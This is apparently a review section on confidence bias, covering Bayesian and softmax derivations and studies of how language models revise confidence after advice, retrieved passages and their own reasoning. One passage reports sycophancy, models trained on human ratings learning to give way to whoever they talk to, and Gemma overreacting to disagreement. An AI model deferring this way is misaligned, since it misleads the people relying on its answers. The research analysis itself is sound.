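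A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the evidence for the true answer has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, while the evidence for the false answer has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If A and B are equally likely at the start and both kinds of evidence follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of A as

(x² − y²)/4 + (x − y)/2 = (x − y) × [(x + y)/4 + 1/2].

The difference x − y now affects the log odds more when the sum x + y is larger. With evidence of 2 for A and 1 for B, the log odds are 1.25 and the probability of A is 78%. With 3 and 2, the log odds are 1.75 and the probability is 85%, although the difference is still 1. If both variances were 1, the probability would be 73% in both cases. When the evidence for a false answer varies little, it is seldom very strong, so strong evidence for one answer is a good sign that the answer is true.

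Webb and colleagues tested whether neural networks would develop such a pattern without being designed to. They trained networks to classify images of varying contrast and noise and, through a separate output, to predict whether each classification was right. Nothing in the training rewarded the networks for favouring the evidence for one answer, yet they became more confident about high-contrast, noisy images than about low-contrast, clean ones that they classified equally accurately. The bias appeared with ten handwritten digits, with photographs of ten kinds of object, and in a two-answer task where networks judged the tilt of a pattern and could decline to answer for a small, certain reward.

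To find the cause, the researchers compressed the training images of two digits into points on a plane. The points for each digit formed a cloud about 2.4 times as long as it was wide, and the two clouds pointed in different directions. An ideal observer that computed confidence from these clouds showed the same bias. When the researchers superimposed two digits and varied their contrasts separately, the ideal observer accounted for 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence, compared with 82% for the chosen-evidence rule and 42% for the balance-of-evidence rule. Something close to a Bayesian calculation therefore described the networks better than a rule that ignores contrary evidence, even though they seemed to ignore it.

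The training images determined how the networks learned to calculate confidence. After standard training, average confidence was 0.05 higher for the strong, noisy images. When only contrast varied in training, the gap grew to 0.27, because a strong signal had reliably indicated accuracy. When only noise varied, the bias reversed, because noise had been the main sign of a likely error. Networks trained on images with a fixed ratio of contrast to noise, as in the test, showed no bias. The bias therefore suited the images the networks had learned from but not the test images.

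### More possible answers than the question offers

Kozyra and colleagues found that the same bias can arise more simply, without a difference in variance. Their observer must choose between two answers but considers k possibilities when computing confidence. Someone judging whether a pattern tilts left or right, for instance, may also be sensitive to its size, contrast or spacing.

Let x₁ to x_k be the evidence for each possibility. The evidence for the true one averages m, the evidence for the others averages 0, and all of it varies with a standard deviation of 1. The log likelihood of possibility i is then, apart from a constant,

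−½(x₁² + … + x_k²) + m·x_i − ½m².

Only the middle term differs from one possibility to another. If all possibilities are equally likely at the start, the other terms cancel and the probability of i is proportional to e^(m·x_i). This is the softmax function, which turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with m·x_i in place of the logit.

Write z_i for the logit of option i, S for the sum of e^(z_j) over all options, and a for the chosen option, so that confidence is p_a = e^(z_a)/S. Raising the chosen option's logit increases both the top and the bottom of this fraction. Differentiating gives

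∂p_a/∂z_a = (e^(z_a)·S − e^(z_a)·e^(z_a))/S² = p_a(1 − p_a).

Raising the logit of a rival i increases only the bottom:

∂p_a/∂z_i = −e^(z_a)·e^(z_i)/S² = −p_a·p_i.

Dividing the first by the size of the second gives the relative weight of evidence for the choice and evidence for that rival:

(1 − p_a)/p_i.

With two options, 1 − p_a is the probability of the only rival, so the ratio is 1 and both sides count equally. With more than two options, 1 − p_a also includes the probability of every other rival, so the ratio is always above 1. If all the rivals are equally likely, the ratio equals the number of rivals.

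| Probabilities | Effect of the chosen logit | Effect of one rival's logit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 (the runner-up) | 1.5 |
| 0.55 and nine rivals at 0.05 | 0.2475 | 0.0275 (any rival) | 9 |

In the last row, a small rise in the chosen option's logit changes confidence nine times as much as the same rise in any one rival's logit. This is fair because a rival at 5% can take only a little probability from the chosen option, while evidence for the chosen option lowers the probability of all nine rivals. If all nine rivals' logits rose by that same small amount, confidence would fall by as much as it rises when the chosen option's logit does.

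The same arithmetic makes confidence depend on the total evidence. Suppose a doctor also considers eight other diagnoses, none of which has any evidence. For the patient with evidence of 3 for A and 1 for B, the probability of A is e³/(e³ + e¹ + 8), or 65%. For the patient with 7 and 5, it is e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵ + 8), or 88%. A is less probable for the first patient because the eight other diagnoses have a combined probability of 26%, compared with less than 1% for the second.

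The account also explains the finding by Sepulveda and colleagues that the bias reverses when people look for the weaker option. Confidence is then the probability that the chosen option is not the stronger one, and Kozyra and colleagues show that the ratio inverts. A fixed quirk in how the brain registers strong signals would not easily produce such a quick reversal.

In the derivation, the bias comes from more competition among options, whereas Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues propose wiring in which confidence comes from units that receive little inhibition. Kozyra and colleagues suggest that the two may be compatible despite the apparent conflict, because a unit that responds mostly to the evidence for one option could approximate a calculation over many options with little computation.

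### Testing the idea on digits

Kozyra and colleagues tested whether the number of possibilities matters in practice by retraining the networks from Webb and colleagues on two to ten kinds of handwritten digit. They made strong, noisy images and weak, clean ones, and adjusted the contrast until the networks classified 55% of each type correctly. Confidence was higher for the strong images, and the gap grew with the number of kinds of digit (p = 0.005). The gap grew more slowly at higher numbers, as the formula predicts.

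An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing between two digits but far better than guessing among ten, so any bias may have been easier to see in networks with more digits. The bias still grew with the number of digits when the researchers repeated the test at 65% and 75% accuracy, and again with each network's accuracy halfway between guessing and perfect.

Further experiments fit the theory less neatly. These networks have an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and "heads", which turn that representation into a classification and a confidence score. When Kozyra and colleagues froze an encoder trained on ten digits and retrained the heads on two to ten, the bias grew with the number of digits the heads handled, but it did not vanish when they handled only two. In those two-digit networks, confidence averaged 0.72 for strong images and 0.70 for weak ones.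 A two-way softmax cannot create this difference, so the bias must have another source as well. The varying contrast of the training images is an obvious candidate. When the heads were fixed at six digits, the bias also grew with the number of digits used to train the encoder.

The confidence score in these networks also comes from a separate output trained to predict correctness, not from the softmax probability of the chosen digit, so the ratio (1 − p_a)/p_i does not directly determine it. Kozyra and colleagues accept that the networks illustrate the theory without sharing its mechanism. The simulations are better evidence that the number of possible answers affects the bias than that it does so through the softmax.

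### Consequences for language models

None of these studies used a language model, so what follows is inferred from the formula. If a question has two options and the researcher computes confidence from the two answer tokens alone, any bias must enter before the softmax, when the network turns the text into logits.

The scale used to measure confidence can hide such a bias or make one appear where none exists. At 70% confidence between two options, adding 1 to the chosen logit raises confidence to 86%, while adding 1 to the rival's logit lowers it to 46%. The fall of 24 points is larger than the rise of 16 only because there is more room below 70% than above it. This does not matter for the very small changes that the formula describes. For larger changes, researchers can use the log odds, log(p_a/(1 − p_a)), which here move by exactly 1 in each direction.

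When a question has several options, some asymmetry is expected and is not an error in itself. If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, adding 1 to the chosen answer's logit raises its log odds by 1, but adding 1 to the runner-up's logit lowers the chosen answer's log odds by only 0.76. This difference follows from the softmax, so a study would have to find a larger difference than the probabilities imply to show that the model is biased in how it uses evidence.

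The ratio depends on how much probability the other tokens hold, so a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens does not guarantee an enormous asymmetry. If a language model gives the answer a probability of 0.70, its main rival 0.29 and all remaining tokens 0.01 in total, the ratio is 0.30/0.29, or 1.03.

When there are several options, researchers also have to decide what counts as evidence against an answer. A test result that favours one rare disease raises the logit of a single rival, and should usually have little effect on confidence in the chosen diagnosis. A result that speaks against the chosen diagnosis lowers its logit, and the log odds should fall by as much as an equally strong supporting result would raise them. A model that ignores the first kind of result may be reasoning well, but ignoring the second kind is harder to defend.

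Neither result constrains verbalized confidence. When a model writes "90%", the softmax sets the probability of writing "90" instead of "80" or "95", but it does not tie that number to the probabilities of the possible answers. Stated confidence could therefore depend more on confirming evidence in a two-option question even if the token probabilities do not. It could also depend equally on evidence for and against the chosen answer in a ten-option question, where the token probabilities cannot. Researchers have to compare stated confidence directly with what an ideal observer would report for the same question and evidence.

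### Rational for which question?

In these accounts, confidence is rational if it follows from certain beliefs, but it may still be wrong for the question someone asked. If the doctor knows that the only possible diagnoses are A and B, the correct confidence is 88% for both patients, and a report of 65% for the first is wrong even if it follows from a longer list of diseases. If other diseases are still possible, 65% and 88% are correct, and the balance-of-evidence rule would overstate confidence in the first patient's diagnosis. Most real diagnoses are closer to this second case than the laboratory tasks are.

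When the list is closed, the mistake is easy to correct in principle. For the first patient, the probabilities of A and B are 65% and 9%, and dividing 65% by their sum gives 88%. The same calculation gives 88% for the second patient. An observer that has all the probabilities and knows the list is closed has no good reason to skip this step.

The account based on extra possibilities also can't explain overconfidence. Considering more possibilities adds terms to the denominator, so with the same evidence it can only lower confidence. That can explain why confidence is lower when both sides have weak evidence, as with the first patient, but not why anyone would exceed the 88% that is correct for a choice between two. The digit networks were also less confident overall when they had more digits to consider. Overconfidence must have another cause, such as training in which strong signals were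 more reliable than they are now.

In simulations by Kozyra and colleagues, considering extra possibilities also makes confidence worse at separating right choices from wrong ones, because confidence then partly reflects chance variation in the evidence for answers that nobody can give. The choices themselves remain just as accurate, because the observer still picks whichever of the two allowed answers has more evidence. Someone who used this confidence to decide which cases to refer to a specialist would choose them less well than someone who calculated confidence from the two allowed answers alone.

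The rational accounts also fail to explain some of the human data. Mazor and colleagues built four models of people who hold true beliefs about the task, see only noisy evidence and use Bayes' rule to compute their confidence from the same evidence as their choice. Two of the models produced higher confidence at higher totals when the task was to choose between two patches. None could explain why, in the detection task, an unusually dark patch made people more confident that a signal was present. Kozyra and colleagues' formula for detection cannot explain this either, because under it weaker evidence in any patch always makes a signal less likely.

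Kozyra and colleagues propose testing their explanation in people by leading participants to expect a wider range of stimuli, showing them the same stimuli as before, and checking whether the bias grows. A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by giving it the same case notes twice, once with the statement that A and B are the only possible diagnoses and once with a list of ten. If the extra confidence at high totals disappears when the model is told that only A and B are possible, the model had been allowing for other diseases. If it persists, and the findings are independent and equally reliable, the model is giving too little weight to the evidence for B.

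## Experiments that give a model outside evidence for and against its answer

In the main controlled study of how language models respond to evidence for and against their answers, Kumaran and colleagues used advice as the evidence. They told a model that another model agreed or disagreed with its answer, then measured how much its confidence changed. They also tested for choice-supportive bias. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The preprint reports that models overreact to disagreement, whereas a positive evidence bias should make them underreact to it.

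### The two-turn design

Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers set the wrong latitude 50% above or below the right one so that their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, would get about three-quarters of the questions right.

After the model answered a question, the researchers told it in a second prompt that another language model, trained on the same dataset, had also answered. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy. The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it, or was also replaced with "xx". The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

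Researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it because the model has no record of an earlier exchange unless the prompt contains it. People remember what they chose, so experiments on people cannot easily separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of having committed to an answer.

The researchers calculated confidence from the logits of the two answer tokens, using a correction called temperature scaling. They divided each logit by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They chose the constant that gave the lowest ECE on 40,000 other questions, which was 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. At that temperature, a logit difference of 6.6 gives 88% confidence instead of 99.9%. With this correction, the model had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88 on its first answers. The researchers then tracked its confidence in the first answer even when it later switched, so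 the figure can fall below 50%.

### How Gemma responded

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. After disagreeing advice, it switched in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and in 39.2% with it shown. When the first answer was shown, the model never switched after agreeing or blank advice.

The choice-supportive bias described earlier is easiest to see with blank advice, which gives the model no reason to change its confidence. Confidence stayed within 0.001 of its starting level on average when the model could not see its answer, but ended up 0.21 too high when it could.

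For the other conditions, the researchers compared the model with an ideal observer that starts from the model's own first confidence, takes the adviser's stated accuracy at face value and applies Bayes' rule. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved the ideal observer's, and agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

Suppose the model gives its first answer, A, a probability of 0.80, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks B. The adviser had a 30% chance of picking B if A is right and a 70% chance if B is right. The probability of A should therefore become

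(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

Ideally, the model's confidence in A would fall by 0.17, and it should keep its answer. If the fall is 2.58 times as large, or 0.43, confidence in A drops to 0.37 and the model switches to B. An adviser would have to be about 87% accurate to justify a fall that large.

The 2.58 is an average and may not apply to this case, but the way Gemma switched answers suggests the same overreaction. An ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence below which Gemma, with its answer hidden, switched more than half the time.

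| Adviser's accuracy | An ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The adviser in the first row is 50% accurate on a two-option question, so its advice provides no information. Yet when it disagreed, Gemma usually changed an answer it had held with 75% confidence.

The contrast between 2.58 and 1.095 probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of advice, because the preprint calculates these ratios from probabilities, which cannot rise above 1. In the worked example, agreement from the same adviser should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90. Even a model that jumped to complete certainty would move only 1.94 times as far as it should. With a 90% accurate adviser, the limit is 1.16 times. Log odds, which the preprint uses in its plots, have no such ceiling. On that scale, the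 fall from 0.80 to 0.37 is 2.3 times the ideal. An equally exaggerated response to agreement would raise confidence to 0.97, a rise in probability 1.6 times the ideal. Gemma's average of 1.095 is well below 1.6, so some asymmetry probably remains.

### Other models

The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger Gemma model and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 500 questions per condition. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o, so the researchers moved its wrong options closer to the right ones. In the table below, the last three rows show the model's average confidence minus the ideal observer's.

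| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence from showing the answer | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Update relative to ideal, opposing advice, answer hidden | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Update relative to ideal, agreeing advice, answer hidden | 1.095 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Gap from ideal, blank advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Gap from ideal, opposing advice, answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
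| Gap from ideal, opposing advice, answer shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.154 after blank advice, apparently just because it was prompted a second time. Up to half of its shortfall after disagreement may therefore be unrelated to the advice. The same drop would also reduce its response to agreement. Gemma 3 12B did not have this problem, so its results are the easiest to interpret.

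When a model can see its own answer, the choice-supportive bias raises its confidence in that answer, while the overreaction to disagreement lowers it. In the two Gemma models these effects nearly cancelled, and final confidence was close to ideal. Testing only that condition might therefore have suggested that these models weigh contrary advice about right. In GPT-4o the overreaction was much stronger than the bias, and the model switched answers in 83.8% of trials after disagreement even when it could see its own answer.

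Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for Gemma 3 12B by subtracting the average confidence boost that came from seeing the answer. They estimated that the model still changed its confidence 2.0 times as much as it should have after an adviser disagreed. This calculation assumes that seeing the answer adds the same amount of confidence whether or not an adviser disagrees, which the experiment does not establish.

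The researchers had no access to the logits of OpenAI's o1-preview, so they could measure only how often it changed its answer. It did so in 42.6% of trials when its answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that disagreed (33.7%), and the researchers did not analyze it further. All five models date from early 2025 or before.

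### Is the model merely copying its answer?

A model shown its earlier answer might repeat it without working through the question again. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real, correct answer.

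The model was therefore reading the question, and simple copying cannot explain the main result. Still, it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, so displaying the answer had some influence even on a trivial task.

Another control tested whether the model gives more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge stored in its network. The researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the text along with the earlier answer. Gemma still switched less often when its answer was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model, which is relevant to ownership bias.

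The pattern also extended beyond geography. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's confidence on a four-option factual quiz, with separate weights for opposing and agreeing advice. The same statistical model then predicted Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems fairly closely.

### What advice can show about positive evidence bias

If models gave more weight to evidence for their answers, agreement should have raised their confidence too much and disagreement should have lowered it too little. Gemma showed roughly the opposite pattern. It also differed from the people in Rollwage and colleagues' experiments, who responded less to dots that contradicted their choice when they had been confident in it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models they tested show no confirmation bias in this setup, but leave open whether the bias would appear under different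 conditions.

When Gemma's first answer was visible, the model's confidence was mostly above 0.9 before it received any agreeing advice. Seeing its own answer may well make agreeing advice more persuasive, but confidence can't exceed 1, so this condition left almost no room to measure the effect.

The way the study measured confidence also limits what it can show. Positive evidence bias is a mismatch between confidence and choice, but here the same two logits determined both the final answer and the final confidence, so if disagreement influenced one too much, it influenced both too much. The experiment is good evidence about how models revise their beliefs, but it could not have detected a bias that affected only a separate confidence report.

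The ideal observer also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although the prompt described the adviser as having trained on exactly the same data. Two such models would tend to get the same cities wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the adviser is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong. The adviser's overall accuracy is still 70%, but disagreement should now lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.73, and agreement should raise it only to 0.82. It would then be reasonable to treat disagreement as more informative than agreement, but both ideal changes are smaller than before, so shared mistakes would make Gemma's reaction to disagreement look even more excessive.

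Deference is a more serious rival explanation. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their replies, which can teach a model to give way to whoever it is talking to, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and that Gemma did not. They also point out that it gave way less often when it was more confident or could see its own answer. These observations rule out blanket deference but not a milder kind, since a model that tends to adopt the adviser's answer has little to change when the adviser already agrees. One could test this by replacing the adviser with an impersonal clue of the same strength, such as the latitude of a neighbouring town.

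### Conflicting findings in medical cases

Nazzal's cases present the evidence for Alzheimer's and depression in the patient's description, without an adviser. The 45 cases covered five levels of evidence, from strongly favouring Alzheimer's to strongly favouring depression. Each level had three cases with clear information, three with conflicting information and three with missing information. Nazzal tested each case with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

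Nazzal concludes that gpt-4.1-nano responded properly to missing information but not to competing evidence. This conclusion rests on a regression that adjusts for each case's distance from the diagnostic boundary. Without that adjustment, the model's average confidence was 81% for clear cases, 77% for conflicting ones and 71% for those with missing information. Confidence was therefore about 4.5 points lower in conflicting cases than in clear ones, and the regression attributes nearly all of that drop to distance. Each unit of distance added 1.08 points of confidence, which means the conflicting cases were about four units closer to the boundary on average.

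The regression also comes close to testing for positive evidence bias. If a clear case and a conflicting case are equally far from the boundary, the conflicting one must contain more evidence for the favoured diagnosis to offset the findings against it, so the chosen-evidence rule predicts higher confidence in that case. The estimated difference was −0.1 points with a standard error of 1.1, so a bias much above two points looks unlikely. The test is rough because the strengths of the findings are Nazzal's own weights, and gpt-4.1-nano may have weighed the findings differently.

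The model's overconfidence on cases that combined moderate evidence for Alzheimer's with signs of depression may simply reflect how little its reported confidence varied. On these cases it reported 76% on average when it was right and 70% when it was wrong. It also reported 70% on clear and 71% on conflicting cases that Nazzal had designed to favour neither diagnosis. Across all 15 combinations, its average confidence ranged only from 64% to 85%. Since 70% seems to have been near the bottom of the model's range, it would have looked overconfident on any group of cases that it often got wrong.

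Small changes in wording also affected confidence. Naming the diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered it by 3.2 points, two-thirds of the effect of missing information. The response to missing information may not be general, since *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani et al., 2026) reports that language models are overconfident when clinical information is missing.

Newer models need to be tested on harder cases. The much stronger gpt-5.5 correctly diagnosed every case that had a correct answer, with average confidence of 79%. It was underconfident overall, but because it made no errors, Nazzal could not examine whether it was more confident in right diagnoses than in wrong ones.

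### Stronger evidence and contrary sentences

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the apparent quality of written evidence. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions with passages that contained the right answer. Each passage came in a more reliable and a less reliable version. For example, one version cited an authoritative source and the other an anonymous post, or one cited a controlled experiment and the other an eyewitness. Other pairs differed in how detailed or recent the evidence was.

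The stronger versions raised verbalized confidence (p = 0.015), but the researchers found no reliable change in token-probability confidence (p = 0.758). For a third model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, stated confidence averaged 98% with an authoritative source and 82% with an anonymous one. Its accuracy (86.5% and 85.5%) and token probabilities (94% and 96%) hardly differed. More detailed passages raised its stated confidence by 3 points while its accuracy fell from 87% to 79.5%.

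Kim and colleagues interpret the flat token probabilities as a failure to reflect how reliable the evidence is. Another possible interpretation is that verbalized confidence responded to signs of quality that made little difference to whether the answer was right. The prompts also differed. The prompt for verbalized confidence asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", while the prompt for token probabilities asked only for a guess, so only the first may have directed attention to the source. The p-values also come from comparing a few averages, so 0.758 is weak support for the view that token probabilities don't vary with the strength of evidence.

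Comparing stronger and weaker support for the same answer cannot show whether a model neglects evidence against it. In another part of the study, which tests this more directly, the researchers had GPT-4 write false versions of the sentences in a correct passage and added these after the originals. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | Verbalized confidence (accuracy) | Token-probability confidence (accuracy) |
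|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.71) |
| Correct passage | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.80 (0.92) |
| Correct passage plus a false version of every sentence | 0.96 (0.92) | 0.83 (0.92) |
| False versions only | 0.88 (0.68) | 0.65 (0.66) |

Pairing each supporting sentence with a contrary one lowered GPT-4o's verbalized confidence by only about 2 points and raised its token-probability confidence. This is not positive evidence bias, although it looks like neglect of contrary evidence. Accuracy did not fall either, so the false sentences had as little influence on GPT-4o's answers as on its confidence.

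GPT-4o may also have had good reason to disregard the additions. It could answer most of these questions without help, and false statements about basic science are often easy to recognise. Many of the sentences may also have been irrelevant to the question. One of the examples that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate includes a sentence about where to find an animation online, and reversing such a sentence doesn't produce evidence against any answer. The true sentences always came first, which could have given them an advantage.

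The results with false passages alone show why it matters how researchers label evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 8% of a set of arithmetic word problems without help and stated 74% confidence. When it received false worked solutions, its accuracy fell to 2% and its confidence rose to 93%. Kim and colleagues class these solutions as conflicting evidence because they conflict with the truth. But if a model adopts a false solution, that solution supports its answer, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that the model ignored evidence.

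### Retrieved documents that disagree

Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. These documents may contradict each other. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models with 8 billion parameters a passage supporting the right answer. In another condition, they added two passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that supported a wrong answer.

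Average stated confidence was about the same with and without the misleading passages, but calibration was much worse with them. ECE rose on average by 31.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model and 35.1% for a version that DeepSeek trained to reason. AUROC also fell. Liu, Wang and colleagues infer that the models pick one answer and report the same confidence they would have reported without any contradiction.

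Confidence that stays level while answers go from right to wrong is a danger for anyone relying on it, but it is poor evidence of a bias toward confirming evidence. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the subject and treats each passage as independent and 90% likely to be right about a choice between A and B. One passage for A, the correct answer, justifies 90% confidence in A. If two more passages support B, one cancels the passage for A and the other leaves 90% confidence in B, so the reader is as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one. Counting only the two passages for B, as the chosen-evidence rule does, would give 99%. Level confidence therefore fits the balance-of-evidence rule at least as well, provided that both misleading passages support the same wrong answer. A more informative experiment would give models one passage for each side and report confidence separately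 for each answer they chose.

Confidence also rose when the researchers put two passages that supported no answer alongside the correct one, whether the added passages were on a related topic or had nothing to do with the question. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant material lowered verbalized confidence, but their irrelevant passage was the only evidence in the prompt, and they compared it with no passage. If extra text can raise confidence by itself, a rise after an extra supporting passage does not prove that the model gave the passage's content too much weight. Experimenters need a neutral passage of similar length for comparison. The models in the *NOVA* experiments also wrote out their reasoning after reading the documents and before giving their confidence, so that reasoning could have affected the final figure too.

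Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to follow a set of rules. One rule was to ignore retrieved passages that contradict each other and rely on internal knowledge instead. This is a crude way to weigh evidence, because the model ignores a reliable passage whenever an unreliable one contradicts it. Training on the full set of rules reduced ECE, with a 10.9% reduction on the kind of question used in training.

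### The missing matched-accuracy test

No study found so far raises the evidence on both sides of a language model's question, holds accuracy fixed and checks whether confidence rises. Kozyra and colleagues ran their matched-accuracy tests on networks that recognise digits. The closest work on language models is Nazzal's regression, which uses one small model and 45 cases and adjusts for the balance of evidence after the fact.

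The latitude questions could be used for such a test if each came with two advisers who had answered independently and disagreed. Both advisers would be 60% accurate in one condition and 90% accurate in the other. An ideal observer with 0.80 confidence in A would stay at 0.80 in both conditions, because the advisers cancel out. A model that counted only the adviser who agreed with it would go to 0.86 in the first condition and 0.97 in the second. A model that overreacted to disagreement, as Gemma did, would lose confidence, and would normally lose more with the better advisers. The researcher would have to hide the model's first answer, check that accuracy stayed equal, and also ask for a verbalized rating, since token probabilities alone cannot separate confidence from the choice.

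## Experiments on reasons and tests that a model produces itself

Unlike an adviser's answer, which can give a model new information, the reasons a model writes come from the same network that produced its answer. If a model writes an argument for A and is then asked how sure it is, that argument is part of its input, and the model may count it as support for A. The same can happen when a model runs only tests that its guess should pass.

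If a model would write three plausible reasons for answer A whether or not A was correct, then by Bayes' rule those reasons should not change its confidence in A. But reasoning can also be very useful, as when a model works through a sum and finds that its first guess was wrong.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses a property of Bayesian updating to detect "belief entrenchment", a systematic drift toward whatever the model already leaned to. A fair reasoner cannot predict which way its own belief will move on average. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance on a set of questions. If further thought raises that to 90% on half of them, a fair reasoner must lower the chance to 30% on the other half, so that the average stays at 60%.

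The property holds for a fixed claim, such as "A is correct", but not for confidence in whichever answer the model finally chooses. If B is the only alternative, the model in the example would finish with A at 90% half the time and with B at 70% the other half. Its average confidence in its final answer would rise from 60% to 80%, and the rise would be justified because the model would also be right 80% of the time. A rise in confidence after reasoning is therefore a fault only if accuracy rises by less.

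### Does writing out reasons raise confidence?

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. The models answered once with only a letter and once after writing at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. The larger rise for wrong answers is less surprising because the models were already more confident in their right answers, which left less room for an increase.

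A better comparison uses only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times. Accuracy is then identical, so any change in ECE comes from confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning also made the model more accurate.

Part of the rise may come from how confidence is measured. Once a model has written an argument that ends in "c", the letter "c" is almost the only sensible way to continue, so the probability of that letter reflects how clearly the text points to it. But this can't explain the whole rise. One question was which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model wrote that all four were symptoms but still gave the right letter, with about 10 points more confidence than when it had answered directly.

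*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the verbalized confidence of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved accuracy and calibration on average, most clearly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, accuracy rose only a little and expected calibration error (ECE) rose much more. Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but it seems to have made the models more confident on these questions anyway.

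The researchers also looked separately at the questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Because none of these answers were right, the ECE equals the average confidence, which rose with effort by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 in Claude. A well-calibrated model could show the same rise. If extra effort makes a model right more often, its confidence should increase, even on questions it still gets wrong, because it can't identify those in advance. The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it includes questions the models got right.

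Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in. The model settles on an answer in its first few tokens, writes further text that fits it, and bases its confidence on how coherent the text is. Each further sentence would then raise the model's confidence without changing the chance that the answer is right. This is close to the chosen-evidence rule, applied to evidence the model has written itself.

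The paper's data don't support this claim. Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions, and its reported expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every level. These results can't both be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it would have to be above 0.25 at every level.

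Other evidence for lock-in is anecdotal. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, moving from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence. It also reports that wrong answers recur more often in longer reasoning and attributes this to confirmation bias, though any answer has more chances to recur in a longer text.

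Two studies suggest the opposite, that longer reasoning lowers confidence. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower verbalized confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between reasoning length and confidence on tasks with several solutions. Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and low confidence, so these correlations could appear even if reasoning raised confidence on every question. The second study also found that as tasks became more complex, confidence fell with long reasoning but stayed high with short reasoning, which is harder to explain by question difficulty.

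Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger thinking budgets. "Overconfident" here means that the model overestimated how confident climate scientists were in their statements, not that it was too confident in its own answers.

### Which words move confidence

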